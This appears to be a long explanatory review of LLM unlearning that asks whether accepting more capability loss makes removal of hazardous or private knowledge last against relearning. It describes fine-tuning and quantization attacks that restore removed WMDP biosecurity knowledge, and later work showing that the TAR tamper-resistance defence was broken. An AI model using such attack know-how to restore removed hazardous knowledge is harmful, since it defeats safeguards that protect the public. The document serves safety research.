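# Does a larger capability cost make unlearning in language models more robust to relearning?

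## Unlearning, its capability cost, and relearning attacks

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A large language model acquires its knowledge during training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The training text may contain things that someone later wants removed, such as private details, passages from copyrighted books, or knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Deleting those documents and retraining would solve the problem, but this costs too much for a large model. Researchers therefore change the trained weights directly, most often by fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on a small amount of data.

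Unlearning tends to remove some knowledge and skills that the model should have kept, because the same weights serve many purposes. The knowledge it was meant to remove also often returns after a little more fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless text. Researchers disagree about whether accepting more damage to the model makes the removal last longer.

### The common objective

Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set holds the data or facts that unlearning is meant to remove. The retain set stands for what the model should still know and do. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, combine the two in one quantity, which training then makes as small as possible:

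L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget loss shrinks as the model forgets the forget set, and the retain loss stays small as long as the model behaves as before on the retain set. The retain coefficient α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts a coefficient λ on the forgetting term instead, so a larger λ means stronger unlearning, whereas a larger α means weaker unlearning. Ideally, the unlearned model matches the retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set.

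Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the prediction loss (the penalty for giving the true text a low probability) on the forget set, whereas ordinary training decreases this loss. It has no retain term. Gradient difference adds one, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) treats gradient ascent as the special case where the retain term's weight, α, is 0. Both methods are known to make the model produce gibberish if training continues too long, because the prediction loss has no upper limit and the weight updates don't fade once the model has stopped giving the forgotten answer. Each further step therefore moves the model further from where it began.

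Negative preference optimization, or NPO, tames that push. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replace the gradient-ascent loss with

(2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the current model gives to a forgotten answer and p₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). At the start p equals p₀ and the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, once the answer has become ten times less likely than it was, the multiplier is about 0.18, and it goes on falling towards zero. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance travelled from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. As β approaches zero the two methods coincide.

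Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, ignores the output and works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads a text. Li and colleagues described an early form, under the name CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text away from an "expert" direction and towards a "novice" one. The form now in use steers them towards a random direction. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

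‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, h₀ is the same activation in the frozen original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c is the steering coefficient, which sets the length of the target vector. Their standard recipe for models with six to eight billion weights uses c = 6.5, α = 1,200 and 500 training steps, and changes only three layers.

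Pruning needs no training. It ranks weights by how much more they matter to the forget set than to the retain set, then sets the top-ranked share to zero. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares an older version of pruning with its own. The older version selects whole neurons. The new one selects individual weights within each row of a layer and subtracts a penalty for weights that matter to the retain set. This penalty has the same role as α elsewhere.

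### What makes unlearning stronger

Unlearning strength is how aggressively a developer applies a method. Each method has several settings, and increasing some of them weakens unlearning rather than strengthening it.

| Control | Where it applies | Change that strengthens unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Retain coefficient α | Gradient difference, RMU, NPO with a retain loss | Lower |
| Steering coefficient c | RMU | Higher |
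| β | NPO | Lower (closer to gradient ascent) |
| Learning rate (size of each step) | All methods that train | Higher |
| Number of steps | All methods that train | More |
| Share of weights set to zero | Pruning | Larger |
| Size of the forget set | All methods | Larger |

The directions are rules of thumb. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both NPO's forgetting and its utility, and that forgetting got worse only above 2. They argue that some retain training helps the model keep its sentence patterns while it loses the facts, as the retrained reference does. The effect of the steering coefficient c also depends on the layer. Activations grow longer in later layers, and Dang and colleagues found that where they are already longer than c, the forget loss does not converge and RMU hardly works. They also tried a variant that scales the target to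 the length of the original activation.

The learning rate and the loss coefficients are separate controls. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, multiplying the whole loss by ten leaves the step size unchanged, so only the ratio between the forget and retain coefficients matters. The size of the forget set also belongs in the table, but enlarging it changes the task as well as the strength of the unlearning, because there is more knowledge to remove.

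### Capability cost and the benchmarks

Capability cost is the drop in performance that unlearning causes on retained knowledge or general benchmarks. The most common measure is MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects. When Li and colleagues applied their method to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%, a capability cost of 1.5 points. An average can hide larger drops in individual subjects. Accuracy fell sharply on the MMLU questions about virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed material.

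Deeb and Roger measure retain accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on questions it should still be able to answer after unlearning. Their main comparison includes only models that lost at most 5% of their original retain accuracy.

A third measure is model utility, from the benchmark *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 invented 200 authors for the benchmark and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. The retrained reference therefore takes little compute, since it only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the authors to be unlearned. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from grading answers in three ways on each of three groups of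 questions (the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world). Because the mean is harmonic, one score near zero makes the whole figure low. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models learn in their original training. Li and colleagues wrote 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts of it. The forget set consists of related research papers and code documents, so the unlearning method never trains on the test questions. A model that has lost the knowledge should score near 25%, the rate for random guessing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures forgetting by WMDP accuracy and utility by MMLU, and uses Wikitext,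 a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set.

Chen and colleagues score TOFU's written answers by extraction strength, since multiple-choice accuracy does not suit them. The experimenter gives the model a question and the opening of the true answer, then lengthens that opening until the model completes the rest word for word. Extraction strength is one minus the fraction of the answer that the model needed. If it needs 5 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model gives the whole answer from the question alone. Even the retrained reference scores about 0.06, presumably because the last word or two of some sentences is easy to guess.

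### Relearning attacks

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to restore the removed knowledge. These attacks matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't control what later users train them on. Companies that keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning face a similar problem. Recovery is the rise in forget-set performance from just after unlearning to just after the attack, and a model is robust if its recovery is small. Jailbreaks are a different test because they use clever prompting and don't change the weights.

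The data an attacker has makes a great difference. In a retain-only attack, the fine-tuning data includes nothing from the forget set. Chen and colleagues run one pass over TOFU's retain set, which also imitates an innocent user who continues to train the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on unrelated everyday tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

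At the other extreme, the attacker has the entire forget set, alone or mixed with retain data. This is the harshest test, and its results are the hardest to interpret, because enough fine-tuning on a fact will teach it to any model, including one that never knew it. Only a comparison with the retrained reference can distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge that the attack added.

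Deeb and Roger designed an attack that avoids the ambiguity. They unlearn a set of facts that they have split at random into two parts, T (628 questions) and V (157 questions). The attacker fine-tunes the model on T only, and the experimenter then tests it on V. The method requires facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, the founding dates of other organizations don't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, so if training on those dates restores the right answer, the answer must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on T (RTT), though "held-out attack" is a plainer name. They report a recovery rate, which is the model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the accuracy that the original model reaches after the same fine-tuning.

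As they acknowledge, the test can miss knowledge that is still in the model. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, recovering T might not help recover V, even though V was still there. So although a high score after the attack proves that the knowledge survived, a low score is only evidence that it did not.

### Two forms of the question

The question is whether recovery shrinks as capability cost grows, for a given model, forget set and relearning attack with a fixed budget. The developer controls capability cost only indirectly, by setting the strength of unlearning. Lowering α and raising the learning rate may affect robustness differently, even at the same capability cost.

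The question also has two forms that are easy to confuse. The first is whether applying a single method more strongly makes it more robust. Deeb and Roger test this by running RMU with retain coefficients from 1,000 down to 0 and attacking each resulting model. The second is whether methods that reduce capability more are more robust than methods that reduce it less. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by scoring a range of methods on forgetting, resistance to recovery and general ability.

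The question can have one answer when comparing different methods and another when turning up a single method, as two invented examples show. Suppose method A lowers MMLU by 2, 6 or 10 points depending on its setting, and relearning always recovers 80% of the knowledge, while method B lowers MMLU by 12 points and relearning recovers 20%. Method B has the larger capability cost and is far more robust, but a developer who turned up method A would lose more capability without gaining any robustness. Now suppose that turning up method C raises its MMLU loss from 10 points to 20 and cuts the recovered share from 60% to 40%, while turning up method D raises its loss from 1 point to 3 and cuts the share from 30% to 20%. Both methods become more robust when turned up, but D is more robust than C at every setting despite its smaller capability cost. Methods differ in much besides their capability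 cost, including how deeply they forget, how many weights they change and which ones, and any of these differences could produce the pattern across methods.

The robustness–capability frontier is the best robustness to relearning attainable at each level of capability cost. Experiments can show only what existing methods achieve, which may fall short of this frontier. Even if those methods show a trade-off, a new method could be more robust than all of them at a lower capability cost.

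One position is that lasting forgetting requires some loss of capability, because the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep share the same weights. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* supports this view with its finding that no method tested did well on all three of its scores. The opposing position is that added damage to capability brings little or no robustness, because robustness depends on other things, such as whether the update falls on weights that the forget set uses and the retain set does not.

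## The case that lasting forgetting must be paid for in capability

The argument for a trade-off has three premises. A model uses many of the same weights and activations for the unwanted knowledge and for knowledge worth keeping, so an edit that removes one damages the other. A developer who wants the model to stay useful must therefore change it very little. A model that has changed very little is easy to change back. If these premises are true, forgetting lasts only when the developer changes the model a lot, which makes it less capable.

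In this form, the argument is that capability loss is necessary for lasting forgetting, but not sufficient. A developer could ruin a model and still leave knowledge in it that a little fine-tuning would recover.

### Shared weights and activations

Maini and colleagues observed this overlap in TOFU and called it knowledge entanglement. They used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Scores fell on all four groups of questions, and they fell faster on material closer to the forget set. The drop was sharp for the remaining invented authors and smaller for real ones.

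TOFU is probably an easy case, because invented biographies have little to do with anything else the model knows. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge has harmful and legitimate uses. For example, a vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge about a virus as a weapon maker. In such subjects, the standard methods alter representations that both uses share, so the model gets worse at the legitimate ones.

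These results show that damage accompanies unlearning, not that sharing causes it. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, and varied how strictly training kept biology apart from everything else. In each layer, they reserved a small group of weights for biology. For a chosen share of the training steps, from none to all, biology articles could change only those weights. They then ran three standard unlearning methods on every model to remove biology, giving the methods no information about the reserved weights.

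At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retain set as the least separated, both under RMU and under a weighted form of gradient ascent. Under the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the least separated lost 1.3 times as much as the most separated, and the error ranges overlap. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models. The experiment shows that overlap increases the capability lost in forgetting, but they never tried to make the models relearn biology, so it doesn't show how much capability must be lost for forgetting to last. It also suggests that the loss isn't fixed, since training the same kind of model differently made it several times smaller.

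For a neighbouring problem there is a mathematical proof. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, study image generators that should stop drawing one concept, such as a horse, and keep drawing others, such as a donkey. They prove that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

The damage γ is how far the edit moves the model's activations on prompts for other concepts. The overlap κ is the fraction of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, so a small ε means robust erasure. L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move.

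In rough outline, robust erasure must lower the chance that the model draws a horse from near 1 to at most ε. That chance can change by at most L per unit of movement in the activations, so the activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the region that moves also represents donkeys and other neighbouring concepts, so their activations move too. Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". If ε and L are the same for both, the minimum damage to neighbouring concepts is three times as large for "horse" as for "castle".

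Their tests of thirteen methods fit the theorem, since none combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbours. But robustness here means resistance to clever prompts while the weights stay fixed. A theorem about relearning would have to require that no fine-tuning run within a given budget restores the knowledge, and then show that meeting this requirement forces changes in what the model uses on the retain set.

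### Why a useful model stays close, and why closeness might matter

Developers keep unlearned models close to the originals by using a retain loss and small learning rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found no learning rate above 10⁻⁵ in three popular benchmarks, whereas Llama-3-8B's developers trained it at up to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the larger figure comes from training a model from scratch, and fine-tuning normally uses lower rates. The effect of the retain loss is clearer. In MUSE, one of those benchmarks, gradient ascent lowered utility by 18% with a retain loss, and by nearly 100% without one even at a small learning rate.

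The premise that a model close to the original is easy to move back is less certain. A survey by Shankar and colleagues describes work linking relearning to the shape of the loss around the unlearned model. Standard NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where the small weight changes made by a relearning attack are enough to reverse the forgetting. This supports the premise for NPO, but sharpness and distance are different properties. A nearby model might resist relearning if the loss around it were flatter.

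Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, offer a more general account of why size and spread matter. They consider a plain network of L layers, where each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies a simple function σ:

f(x) = σ(W_L σ(… σ(W₁x)))

Unlearning adds a change Eᵢ to the weights of each layer i. The output then changes by approximately

Σᵢ (W_L ∘ … ∘ Eᵢ ∘ … ∘ W₁)(x) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (W_L ∘ … ∘ Eⱼ ∘ … ∘ Eᵢ ∘ … ∘ W₁)(x) + …

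where ∘ means applying one layer after another. Each term in the first sum contains the change to a single layer, with all other layers as they were. Each term in the second sum contains the changes to two layers, and later sums contain three or more.

If the changes are small, or confined to a few layers, the first sum dominates. The output may look very different while most of the internal representations survive, and a little training can restore the behaviour. Large changes spread over many layers make the later sums dominate, and the representations drift too far for brief training to repair.

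If each of 32 layers strengthens a signal by 0.1%, the total increase is 3.25%, and the single-layer terms account for 3.2 percentage points of it. If each layer strengthens the signal by 10% instead, the signal grows to about 21 times its original size, and the single-layer terms account for less than a sixth of the increase.

Xu and colleagues add that accuracy can collapse without any deep change. A small shift in the weights near the output can change answer probabilities enough to make the model answer wrongly, even though the earlier layers still represent the knowledge. A model can therefore lose much of its capability through a shallow change that relearning easily undoes, which complicates the trade-off view.

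Xu and colleagues present this account as an intuition, and it relies on strong simplifications. The network has no attention and none of the shortcut connections that carry information past layers in a real language model, and the expansion treats the layers as linear. The account also doesn't explain why relearning should fail after a large change. Subtracting every Eᵢ would restore the original model whatever their size, so the difficulty must lie in finding how to reverse the changes with little data and few training steps. The expansion doesn't include the amount of data or the number of steps.

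The account also does not separate the forget set from the retain set. A large change to the model could in principle affect only the forget set, and it would then last without reducing capability. The account therefore explains why mild unlearning was reversible in Xu and colleagues' experiments and very aggressive unlearning was not, but it does not prove that lasting forgetting requires a loss of capability. Xu and colleagues also report one seemingly irreversible case with limited damage, though only against attackers who had no forget data.

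### Quantization: forgetting that rounding undoes

The most striking evidence that unlearned models stay close to the originals came from quantizing them. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a small number of values. In October 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels with six variants of gradient ascent and NPO, then quantized the results. For methods with a retain term, the models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Rounding to 8 bits restored little. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) later found a smaller but still large effect on the news data, where retained knowledge rose from about 13% to 54%.

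The rounding rule explains the result. With N bits, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a block is 200, the 4-bit values are 25 apart, and every weight from −12.5 to 12.5 rounds to 0. The 8-bit values are about 1.6 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 4, the change is therefore lost at 4 bits but may survive at 8. Real updates are even smaller relative to the spacing. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives a typical change per weight of about 10⁻⁶ in Llama-3.1-8B, where the 4-bit spacing is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. If weights lie evenly between the rounding boundaries, a shift of that size changes the rounded value of only about one weight in 800, so the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original.

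Quantization also undid most of the damage to capability. On the news data, gradient ascent with one kind of retain term had lowered the score on retained knowledge to 23.1. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised the score to 45.8, close to the 48.2 of the original model after quantization.

The methods without a retain term give mixed support to the trade-off view. Gradient ascent alone reduced every knowledge score to zero, leaving the model useless, and the scores stayed at zero after quantization. NPO alone also reduced every score to zero, but on the news data, 4-bit quantization brought the score for the forgotten knowledge back to 25.4, about half what the original model scored when quantized. The weights had not moved far enough for the forgetting to survive quantization, even though the model had lost all measured capability.

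Relearning can undo unlearning that survives quantization. Quantization uses no training data and rounds each weight to the nearest grid value, whether or not that helps recover knowledge. Because it adds no information, any knowledge that returns must have remained in the weights. In relearning, training data guides the weight changes, which can continue for many steps, so it can reverse a change that is too large for rounding to erase. Xu and colleagues found such cases, in which fine-tuning restored badly damaged models and quantization did not. The quantization result is strong evidence that utility-preserving unlearning makes small changes, but only indirect evidence that larger changes would stop an attacker.

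Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to make the changes larger without losing utility. Their method, SURE, raises the learning rate and updates only the parts of the network where the forget loss has the largest gradients. The effect on utility varied widely. When added to gradient ascent with a retain term on the novels, SURE cut the forgotten knowledge that survived quantization from 33.7 to 4.8, but truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. When added to the matching form of NPO, it cut word-for-word recall after quantization from 66.0 to 0, while truthfulness rose slightly and the score on retained knowledge fell from 57.0 to 46.1. *QUAIL* (2026) also describes a tension between cautious updates and robustness to quantization. It reports easing this tension, with competitive utility, by making the model's outputs on the forget set differ by a set margin large enough to survive rounding.

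### Tamper-resistant safeguards

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence against fine-tuning. TAR adapts meta-learning, which usually prepares a model to learn new tasks in a few steps, to make the model learn hazardous material badly.

The developer begins with an ordinary unlearning step similar to RMU. Then come 750 rounds of further training. In each round, the program simulates an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps, measures how the attacked model behaves on other hazardous text, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the attack would achieve less. The quantity to minimize is

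λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights before the attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. An alternative that simply raised the attacker's loss worked poorly, because the loss jumped in the first few steps and then fell again. λ_TR sets the weight on resistance, and λ_retain the weight on keeping other abilities.

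The table gives Tamirisa and colleagues' results for removing biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The MMLU figures exclude closely related subjects, and the last column shows the average across 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | MMLU (%) | WMDP biosecurity before attack (%) | WMDP biosecurity after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
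| TAR's first stage alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR at its stronger setting was far more robust than RMU but lowered MMLU accuracy by 12.6 points. Across the three subjects Tamirisa and colleagues tested (biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity), MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points. They describe a trade-off between robustness and general capability, similar to the one in image recognition, where models that resist deliberately misleading images are less accurate on ordinary ones. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 reduced MMLU accuracy by 7.8 points and accuracy after attack by 4.7 points. Recovery fell from 10.6 points to 7.1. The trade-off view predicts this pattern, but two settings are limited evidence.

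The first-stage model fits this case less well. It lost 7.6 points of MMLU, yet attacks brought most of the hazardous knowledge back. TAR with λ_TR = 1 lost only 4.8 points and was much more robust. Simulating the attacks during training affected robustness far more than the amount of capability lost.

Later tests found TAR less robust. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. Each attack raised WMDP biosecurity accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's score, in at least one run. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone also restored much of the knowledge, so TAR had not removed it. The researchers suspect that the defence worked by making the attacker's training unstable, an instability that small changes to the attack could prevent. In an MIT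 master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Sarah Zhang similarly found that the same attack succeeded from some starting conditions and failed from others.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software bug that had limited their tests to orderings of the training data already used in TAR's training. After fixing it, they found that resistance held fairly consistently for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied at 1,000. They acknowledge that resistance remains weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning.

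The model also lost more capability than its MMLU score showed. Qi and colleagues found that its score fell from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU, but from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) followed eleven models through 500 steps of attack and scored them on safety and general capability together. TAR came last, with a high safety score of 0.917 but a capability score of only 0.144. They define safety as one minus accuracy on WMDP, so TAR's accuracy was about 8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so much of the apparent safety probably came from a model that could no longer answer properly. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed that general accuracy fell during attacks that TAR withstood, and they regard this as a problem for the attacker.

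TAR therefore gave up capability to delay many attacks, but the knowledge stayed in the model and a persistent attacker could recover it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every unlearning method tested, with fine-tuning among the most effective attacks. These failures don't refute the claim that robustness requires losing capability, but they remove what looked like its best example.

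Comparisons between methods still offer some support. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, PALU was the best method at forgetting on one test and scored 87.1% for resistance to recovery, but it halved the model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Methods also differ in other ways, though, so something other than the damage may have produced the resistance.

### What the view predicts

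The strict form of this view predicts that no method will strongly resist a well-funded relearning attack while losing little capability. One clear counterexample would refute it, provided the test used several attacks and random seeds, since TAR looked robust until others repeated the attacks. A damaged model that relearns easily would not refute it, because the strict form treats damage as necessary but not necessarily sufficient.

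A developer deciding how hard to apply a method needs a stronger claim, that sacrificing more capability makes unlearning more robust to relearning. If so, recovery under a fixed attack should fall as unlearning strength rises, while the model still works. If recovery stays level until the model collapses, the extra damage has had no useful effect.

If these premises hold, models whose weights have moved further from the original should be harder to restore. Robust removal should reduce capability more for dual-use knowledge than for isolated facts, and less in models that keep subjects apart, like Wybitul and colleagues'. If large changes confined to the parts of the model that the forget set uses last with little loss of capability, then distance and damage are not linked as the argument assumes, and it gives no reason to expect a trade-off.

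## The case that added damage buys no robustness

Unlearning may reduce a model's other abilities because it changes the wrong parts of the model. Sondej, Yang and Windys came to this view in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (June 2025), after eight months and hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method they tried made the model do badly on the forget set, but fine-tuning usually restored the knowledge almost at once. Methods designed to limit disruption to the rest of the model resisted relearning much better than the others. If they are right, capability loss comes from poorly targeted edits, and a developer who accepts more of it gains no robustness.

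### Breaking a concept to suppress a fact

A model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" less often if it loses the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to put a noun after "is". When Sondej, Yang and Windys made a model unlearn this one sentence, it also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, studied the same effect in a one-billion-weight model. They compared the weight update that unlearns the Paris sentence with the updates for other sentences, on a scale where 100% means two updates point in the same direction. The match was 84% with "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but 54% with the German version of the Paris sentence and 4% with the Portuguese version. Unrelated facts, such as that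 salt contains sodium, matched at about 10%. These figures suggest that the update had more to do with English sentences about capitals than with France, though they compare directions and don't measure how much accuracy the model would lose on Spain. Sondej, Yang and Windys guessed that the model was mostly forgetting how to read the English word "capital" in that context.

They suspect that the same thing happens with hazardous biology. If unlearning suppresses dangerous facts by disabling general biological concepts, then training on harmless biology texts, which use those concepts constantly, can repair the concepts and bring back the dangerous facts. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts by training on independent ones.

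### A toy example

Some invented numbers make the argument precise. Let the forgotten answer have strength g × s and a retained answer have strength g × t. Here g is a general concept (the meaning of "capital"), s is the specific link between France and Paris, and t is the link between Italy and Rome. All three start at 1. Retain-only training takes small steps that reduce the loss ½(gt − 1)², whose gradients are

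∂/∂g = (gt − 1)t,  ∂/∂t = (gt − 1)g,  ∂/∂s = 0

Suppose the developer cuts g to 0.1. Both answers fall to 0.1, which is a large capability cost. Retain-only training then raises g and t together until gt is back at 1. This training keeps g² − t² constant, so it ends with g at about 0.79 and t at about 1.27. The forgotten answer therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.79, although the attacker never trained on it. If ten retained answers share g, each with its own t, g rises further and the forgotten answer reaches 0.96.

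If the developer instead cuts s to 0, the forgotten answer disappears and the retained answer stays at 1. The retain loss is already zero, so every gradient is zero, and s stays at 0 however long the attacker trains on retain data.

A second retained answer could also need the specific link, with strength s × u and u = 1, such as the answer to which country the Eiffel Tower's city governs. Cutting s to 0 destroys this answer too, so the deletion now damages a retained capability. Training on retain data can then undo the deletion, because the gradient on s is now (su − 1)u = −1. This training raises s to about 0.79, which also restores the forgotten answer.

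| Edit | Retained answers after edit | Forgotten answer after edit | Forgotten answer after retain-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut g to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Cut s to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut s to 0 when a second retained answer needs s | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

In this example, retain data can undo exactly the edits that harm retained answers. The held-out attack works the same way. If each forgotten fact has its own s, training on some of the forgotten facts repairs a damaged g, which brings back the other facts whose s is intact. It can't restore an s that is missing from another fact. An attacker who already has the forgotten fact can train on it directly and restore its s.

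### Evidence from trained models

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a close parallel in TOFU. They made a chat model with seven billion weights forget ten of its invented authors, then tested it on questions asking for each author's full name. The first relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, including their names. The second contained full-name questions about different authors. After 23 steps, the first set had restored none of the forgotten names and the second had restored 80%.

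The shared wording of the answers seems to act as g here. During unlearning, the loss rose more on stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the names. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the stock phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any retraining.

To find shared parts of a model's activations, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them on biosecurity text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top fifty directions also account for 36% of the variation on the retain set. They correspond to words like "virus" and "outbreaks", and even "the", while lower-ranked directions respond to narrow details of the forget set. Of the weight changes the paper analyses, 34% of those made by a simulated attacker fell in the top fifty directions, as did 33% to 41% of those made by standard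 unlearning methods.

Overlap alone doesn't prove that the attacker reverses the edit. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured reversal directly and found that relearning often undid more than 90% of the change in the most variable directions, and much less in the others. A simplified theory in the same paper gives the fraction undone as

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance in a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose 100 steps undo 90% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, 100 steps undo about 2%, and reaching 90% takes 10,000 steps.

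The size of the original change doesn't appear in the formula. If the developer pushes ten times as far in the first direction, the attacker needs only another 100 steps to shrink what remains to the same size as before. So in this theory a stronger push delays the attacker, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the push's size, whereas a better choice of direction multiplies the number of steps the attacker needs. The theory treats the network as linear around its current weights, so it may fail for very large changes.

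Shared concepts are probably only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks small enough to read weight by weight. Each network learned to detect several groups of inputs, responding when every input in any one group was on. They then erased one group and trained the network on the others for up to 60 passes. Even when the groups had no inputs in common, this training brought back the erased group in 46% of runs after erasure by gradient ascent, and in 83% after erasure by subtracting the weight change produced by learning the group. The weights moved almost straight back along the path of the erasure. One neuron can help detect several groups, so unrelated facts may still share weights.

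The same experiment also supports the selectivity view. A new network, trained to imitate the original on only the other groups, kept its ability on them. Further training on those groups never restored its ability on the missing group, and neither did training on a mixture that included the missing group. The removal lasted without any measured loss of other capabilities, although it required training a new network.

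### A weak claim and a strong one

The selectivity argument can support two claims. The weak claim is that extra strength adds no robustness in the methods developers now use, because those methods apply it to shared concepts. This is compatible with the strict trade-off view. The strong claim is that capability cost and robustness are largely independent, because where the edit falls determines how long it lasts. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi endorse the strong claim: "Selectivity, not update strength, is what makes unlearning stick." If they are right, developers should be able to remove much of what a model knows lastingly and with little loss of capability, and the trade-off view is wrong.

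The most direct evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs by Sondej and Yang. In each run they recorded the model's WMDP accuracy just before the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, then let unlearning continue and applied the same fine-tuning attack at the end. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that came after the 0.1% mark, but it never raised accuracy above the level at that mark, so the earlier forgetting lasted. Sondej and Yang think this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed much more damage, found almost no robustness.

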